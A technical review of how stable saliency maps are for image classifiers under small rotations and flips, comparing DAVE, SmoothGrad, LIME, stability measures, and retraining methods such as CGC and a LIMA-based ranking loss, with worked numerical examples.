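Without noise, a discrepancy of 0.01 in the output could have a gradient of length 10. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the smoothed gradients can differ by at most 0.1. If the original's smoothed gradient has length 1, their cosine similarity is at least 0.995.

Nearly equal outputs imply nearly equal maps as long as the maps are noise-averaged full gradients and the outputs, compared as logits rather than probabilities, agree on the noisy copies as well as the clean image. Interpolated rotations are also only approximately orthogonal. DAVE meets these conditions only in part, since it leaves out operator variation and Wróbel and colleagues measured probabilities on images without added noise.

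This bound also suggests a threshold for $r$. If $g$ is the smoothed gradient, a linear model would predict that the noise typically changes the logit by $\sigma\lVert g\rVert$. Keeping $r$ below 0.3 times this amount guarantees a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. For example, if the predicted change is 1, the guarantee holds when rotation changes the logit by less than 0.3. The bound is a worst case, so wider rotation ranges may also work.

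### Noise levels in SmoothGrad and kernel widths in LIME

For SmoothGrad, Smilkov and colleagues recommended noise of about 10 to 20% of the pixel range, based on how example maps looked. Later experiments have stayed close to this. Ye and Farnia used 15% in their comparisons, and Xu-Darme and colleagues used a noise level of 0.2. These settings are the same for all images, like DAVE's 20 degrees.

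Results from Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest that the best width depends on the size of the change the map should explain. The team tested whether each map could predict the logit after a tiny change chosen to lower it, about as large as turning one pixel from white to black. The relative prediction error was 0.07 for the plain gradient and 0.10 for SmoothGrad. When the team deleted up to half the pixels, starting with the highest-scoring ones, SmoothGrad did better, scoring 3.81 against the plain gradient's 5.84 (lower is better).

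A wide average may therefore predict large changes better and tiny ones worse. The evidence is weak, because the test used 50 images and only 10 noise samples per SmoothGrad map, and the prediction errors varied a lot between images.

LIME has an explicit width setting. It hides random regions of an image, records the model's outputs, and fits a linear model whose coefficients serve as the attribution. Copies closer to the original count for more, with weight

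$$e^{-D^2/\kappa^2},$$

where $D$ is the distance from the original and $\kappa$ is the kernel width. A copy at distance 0.3 gets a weight of 0.24 when $\kappa$ is 0.25, and 0.70 when $\kappa$ is 0.5.

DAVE instead weights all angles up to 20 degrees equally and ignores larger ones. A weight that falls steadily to zero at the edge would halve the drift error and increase the noise error by about 15%. In the invented example above, this lowers the total error from 0.26 to 0.21 at a width of 20 degrees. Changing the weights could therefore help as much as changing the width.

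With LIME, a user can also choose the widest kernel for which the linear model still predicts the network's outputs to a required accuracy. This wouldn't work as well for DAVE, because its averaged weights leave out operator variation and so aren't meant to predict how the output changes. Another option is to tune the width on separate images, as *Playing the Network Backward* did for its baselines' settings. The choice then depends on the score used for tuning. A localisation score would favour a width whose maps outline the object well, even if the network relied on the background.

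### Choosing a width for one image

The figures below are invented. They describe one photograph and two competing classes, with the same values for both directions of rotation. Map similarity is the cosine similarity between the upright map and the aligned map at each angle. The last column gives this similarity after averaging each map over noise but not over rotations.

| Angle | Probability | Logit margin | Similarity, single maps | Similarity, noise-averaged maps |
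|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.998 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5° | 0.996 | 5.6 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 10° | 0.992 | 4.8 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 20° | 0.968 | 3.4 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| 30° | 0.818 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

If the probability may change by at most 0.05, the width is 20 degrees. If the margin must keep at least three quarters of its upright value (4.5), the width is 10 degrees. If the similarity between single maps must be at least 0.7, the width is 5 degrees. All three tolerances are arbitrary, but none is obviously unreasonable.

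The probability gives the widest range because softmax is nearly saturated. Between 0 and 20 degrees the margin falls by 43%, while the probability falls by only 0.03. The similarity of single maps gives the narrowest range, but it is probably too strict because noise that averaging would remove also lowers the similarity. After noise averaging, the same similarity threshold of 0.7 gives 10 degrees, which agrees with the range from the margin.

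A width of 10 degrees is therefore a sensible choice for this photograph. If the maps at 5, 10 and 20 degrees all highlight the bird's head, the exact width hardly matters. If the highest scores move from the head to the wing as the width grows, the map at 20 degrees probably includes evidence that the model uses only when the picture tilts. The five angles also leave large gaps, and a prediction can fail at 7 degrees but recover by 10, so checking every degree before averaging is worthwhile.

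## Whether the map or the model is unstable: evidence from retraining

Wróbel and colleagues treat the differences between aligned maps as errors and average the maps to remove them. But a model can shift to different evidence while its output stays the same, as the head-and-wing example in the previous section showed. A faithful map should then change, and averaging would hide the change.

The shift can also be abrupt. Suppose a model's goldfinch logit is the larger of two scores, one for the head and one for the wing. In the upright image, the head scores 4.0 and the wing 3.9. After a 5-degree rotation, the head scores 3.9 and the wing 4.0. The logit is 4.0 both times, but the gradient map marks only the head in the first image and only the wing in the second, and both maps are correct. *ExSum* (2022) makes the same point with a decision tree whose first split separates a value of 2.99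 from one of 3.01. Two nearly identical inputs go down different branches, where the tree may use entirely different features.

### What an average can still describe

Defenders of averaging can reply that the single maps are misleading too. If we black out the head in the upright image, the logit falls only from 4.0 to 3.9, because the model then relies on the wing. An average that splits the attribution equally between the head and the wing is arguably a better account of what the model relies on for this image and slightly rotated copies of it.

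This kind of redundancy seems to be common, at least in convolutional networks. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) searched for the smallest sets of patches that were enough for a confident classification. Images had about two such sets each with no patch in common, and about five if the sets could share one patch.

Whether to average also depends on what the map is for. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) consider a classifier that relies on the object and on background noise that matters in some images but not others. Someone debugging the classifier needs an exact trace from output to input, including the noise, while someone trying to understand both the classifier and what it models needs the evidence it uses consistently across nearby inputs. They argue that the explanation may have to be more stable than the model itself to serve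 the second purpose.

Averaging loses some information. A model whose logit is the mean of the head and wing scores would also give half the attribution to each, but at every angle. Reporting the spread of the individual maps beside their average would distinguish the two models. If the head's attribution is 1 in half of the aligned maps and 0 in the other half, its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.5, whereas a constant attribution of 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.

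DAVE already computes 50 maps per image, so measuring their spread would take almost no extra computation. A large spread alone doesn't show that the model switched evidence, because noisy gradients also produce one. Plotting the head's score against the angle would help distinguish the two. A score that is high near 0 degrees and low beyond 10 suggests a real switch, while a score that fluctuates at every angle looks more like noise.

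### Judging stability against the model's behaviour

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) distinguishes the sensitivity of a model from the sensitivity of its explanations, and describes explanations that change even though the model is robust as the more interesting case. A stability measure has to take the model into account to detect such cases.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, divide the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the model's internal representation:

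$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{e(x)-e(x')}{e(x)} \right\rVert}{\max\left(\left\lVert \dfrac{h(x)-h(x')}{h(x)} \right\rVert,\ \varepsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, $h$ is the representation in a hidden layer, and $x'$ ranges over slightly perturbed inputs that get the same predicted class. The small constant $\varepsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. If the explanation and the representation both change by 40%, the ratio is 1. If the explanation changes by 40% but the representation changes by only 2%, the ratio is 20, and the explanation method is more likely to be the cause of the instability.

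Their toy example shows why the predicted class isn't enough. They trained a small network to separate two classes of points, then perturbed some points slightly. Every perturbed point kept its predicted class, but some had internal representations that resembled those of the other class. Their main experiments used tabular data on credit, bail and income, not images.

The ratio would need careful interpretation for a rotated photograph. Rotation moves content between a ViT's tokens, and the features of the encoders described earlier still depend on the angle. The representation would therefore change even if the model used the same parts of the bird, and that change would make an unstable map seem justified.

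The midpoint test by Xu-Darme and colleagues, described in the previous section, uses the model's output instead of its representation. If $s$ is the map and $g$ the logit, the gap between the two linear predictions for nearby images $x$ and $x'$ works out as:

$$D = \left|\ \tfrac12\big(s(x)+s(x')\big)^\top (x'-x)\; -\; \big(g(x')-g(x)\big)\ \right|.$$

The score is the largest value of $D/\lVert x'-x\rVert$ over the nearby images tested. $D$ is small when the average of the two maps accurately predicts how much the logit changes between the images. For $g = x^2$, the gradient is 2 at $x=1$ and 4 at $x=2$. The average gradient correctly predicts a change of 3, so $D$ is 0 even though the map has doubled. A constant map of 1 predicts a change of 1, giving $D = 2$.

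The measure therefore doesn't penalise a map for following real changes in the model. However, $D$ depends only on the part of the maps along the line between the two images, so maps can differ a lot in other directions without affecting $D$.

Across seven explanation methods, the usual stability measure had an average rank correlation of 0.49 with six measures of correctness, and the new one had about 0.73. Two of the six use the same linear prediction as the new measure. Without those two, the averages are 0.33 for the usual measure and 0.59 for the new one. This still favours the new measure, but seven methods are a small sample.

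Neither group tested rotations. Another way to investigate where the instability comes from is to keep the attribution method and change the model.

### Earlier training for consistent maps

*Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning* (Pillai et al., 2021) adds a term called CGC to the training loss of an image classifier. The term lowers the loss when the Grad-CAM map of a transformed image matches the original image's map after the same transformation, and raises it when the transformed image's map also matches the maps of other images. Without the second part, a network could satisfy the term by producing the same map for every image.

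Consistent maps don't guarantee consistent evidence. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 with CGC on brain scans. The share of the map's score that fell inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%, but of three faithfulness measures, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. They didn't measure how consistent the maps were under transformation, so the experiment doesn't show whether CGC made them more consistent, as it is designed to do.

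### Training the model to keep its evidence

*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, a July 2026 preprint by Jiao, Chen and colleagues, addresses the concern that a model can learn to produce matching gradient maps without changing what it relies on. The preprint's method therefore takes its training signal from a search that tests the model's output directly.

The search, called LIMA, divides the image into regions and starts from an all-black picture. At each step it reveals the region that most increases a score with three parts:

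- the probability of the predicted class when the model sees only the revealed regions
- the model's confidence in its output on those regions
- the drop in the class probability when those regions are removed from the full image

During training, the search stops once the revealed regions alone give the class a probability of 0.7. The result is an ordered list of regions.

Jiao and colleagues then transform the image and move the listed regions with it. At each step, the model should score the corresponding region $r^*$ above every other candidate $r$ by a margin $\delta$. The ranking loss averages the shortfalls over all steps and candidates:

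$$\text{average of}\ \max\big(0,\ q(r) - q(r^*) + \delta\big),$$

where $q$ is the search score after adding a region to those already revealed. Suppose $r^*$ scores 1.8, two other candidates score 1.5 and 1.9, and the margin is 0.2. The first candidate adds no penalty and the second adds 0.3, so the loss for that step is 0.15. A further term penalises the model if the complete set of corresponding regions doesn't reach the stopping probability in the transformed image.

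The loss applies only to images that the model classifies correctly and confidently and for which the search found a compact set of regions. The ordinary classification loss stays in place throughout.

### The results for flipped images

Jiao and colleagues define stability as the overlap between the regions that LIMA finds before and after a horizontal flip. They divide the area that the two regions share by the area that at least one of them covers. They then multiply this score by the fraction of the image that neither region covers if that fraction is less than one third, so two identical regions that fill 70% of the image score 0.30 instead of 1.

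These are the results before and after retraining. The region sizes come from the paper's ImageNet-1K test and the other rows from ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes:

| Measure | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.60% → 93.32% | 92.18% → 91.91% |
| Stability under flips | 0.14 → 0.27 | 0.15 → 0.23 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.450 → 0.684 | 0.431 → 0.549 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.136 → 0.052 | 0.140 → 0.021 |
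| Share of the image in the region | 55% → 31% | 57% → 37% |

Stability nearly doubled on ViT-B/16, and accuracy fell by 0.28 points. In the same comparison, ViT-B/16 trained with CGC had a stability of 0.13, no better than the original model. That version of CGC replaced Grad-CAM with a gradient-based map designed for transformers.

Much of the improvement could come from the regions shrinking. Two unrelated regions that each cover 55% of an image at random score about 0.08 on this measure, mostly because the penalty applies, while two that each cover 31% score about 0.18. For ViT-L/16, the same calculation gives 0.07 before retraining and 0.23 after, and 0.23 is also the stability that Jiao and colleagues report for the retrained model.

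This baseline is only rough. It would be lower if region sizes vary a lot between images, and higher if the regions cluster around the centre. The paper also gives three different region sizes, from 24% to 37%, for what seems to be the same retrained ViT-B/16. But an ablation of the search score supports the same conclusion. The version with the largest regions, 81% of the image, had a stability of 0.05, while the two with the smallest, 33% and 37%, had 0.26 and 0.27. A proper baseline would compare each region with a similarly sized region from an unrelated image.

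Insertion and deletion measure the class probability as LIMA's regions are revealed or removed in order. Both use the search that supplied the training signal, and the ranking loss trains the model on partly blacked-out images. The gains show that the retrained model can recognise an object from less of the picture, but they are weaker evidence that its maps have become more faithful. On ViT-B/16, the share of the LIMA region inside the object's box rose from 0.55 to 0.68, while the share for the gradient-based map rose only from 0.74 to 0.75.

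A flip is also a gentler test than a small rotation. It maps the patch grid onto itself and needs no interpolation, and ViTs are often trained on flipped images. The stability scores therefore can't show whether retraining helps when a 5-degree rotation changes which parts of the image share a patch.

### The results for rotated images

Rotation enters the numerical results only through classification accuracy, and only for two convolutional networks. Jiao and colleagues rotated ImageNet images by 15, 30 and 45 degrees in each direction, and also cropped, warped and shrank them:

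| Test images | ResNet-50 | Change | ConvNeXt-B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80.34 → 80.22 | −0.12 | 83.75 → 83.45 | −0.30 |
| Cropped | 72.58 → 72.61 | +0.03 | 78.07 → 77.94 | −0.13 |
| Rotated | 67.65 → 68.34 | +0.69 | 75.38 → 75.22 | −0.16 |
| Warped | 77.82 → 78.45 | +0.63 | 80.04 → 80.83 | +0.79 |
| Shrunk | 75.82 → 76.67 | +0.85 | 78.89 → 79.71 | +0.82 |

The average gain over the four transformations is 0.55 points for ResNet-50 and 0.33 for ConvNeXt-B. Rotation originally lowered ResNet-50's score by 12.7 points, and retraining recovered 0.7 of them. ConvNeXt-B became slightly worse on rotated images. If the consistency under flips reflects a more general tendency to rely on the same evidence, that tendency barely improves the recognition of rotated images.

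For ViT-B/16, the paper says that retraining helps under every transformation, but it gives no accuracy figures for rotation. The preprint still contains drafting notes, including one to supply the quantitative support. It shows a few maps of rotated images but doesn't measure how well they agree.

### What retraining can reveal about the original model

The search method was the same before and after retraining, so any gain in stability beyond the effect of region size must come from the model. Retraining can apparently remove part of the inconsistency. But we can't infer from this how much of the original inconsistency came from the attribution method, because changing the model can also hide a weakness in the method.

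Suppose the bird's head alone gives the original model a probability of 0.71 for "goldfinch" and the wing alone gives 0.70. Flipping the image swaps the two values. A search that picks the region with the higher value chooses the head in the original image and the wing in the flipped one, so the overlap is zero, although either region would be sufficient in both images. Retraining then raises the head to 0.80 and lowers the wing to 0.60 in both images, and the overlap becomes 1. The flip changed each of the original model's probabilities by only 0.01. The search was unstable because the two regions were nearly tied, and retraining widened the gap between them.

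In another model, the head's probability might fall from 0.71 to 0.30 after the flip, which would be a real change in the evidence. Both models could have the same stability score, before and after retraining. To distinguish them, one can keep only the original regions in the flipped image and check whether they still support the class. Jiao and colleagues compute this probability for their training loss, but they don't report it for the original ViTs.
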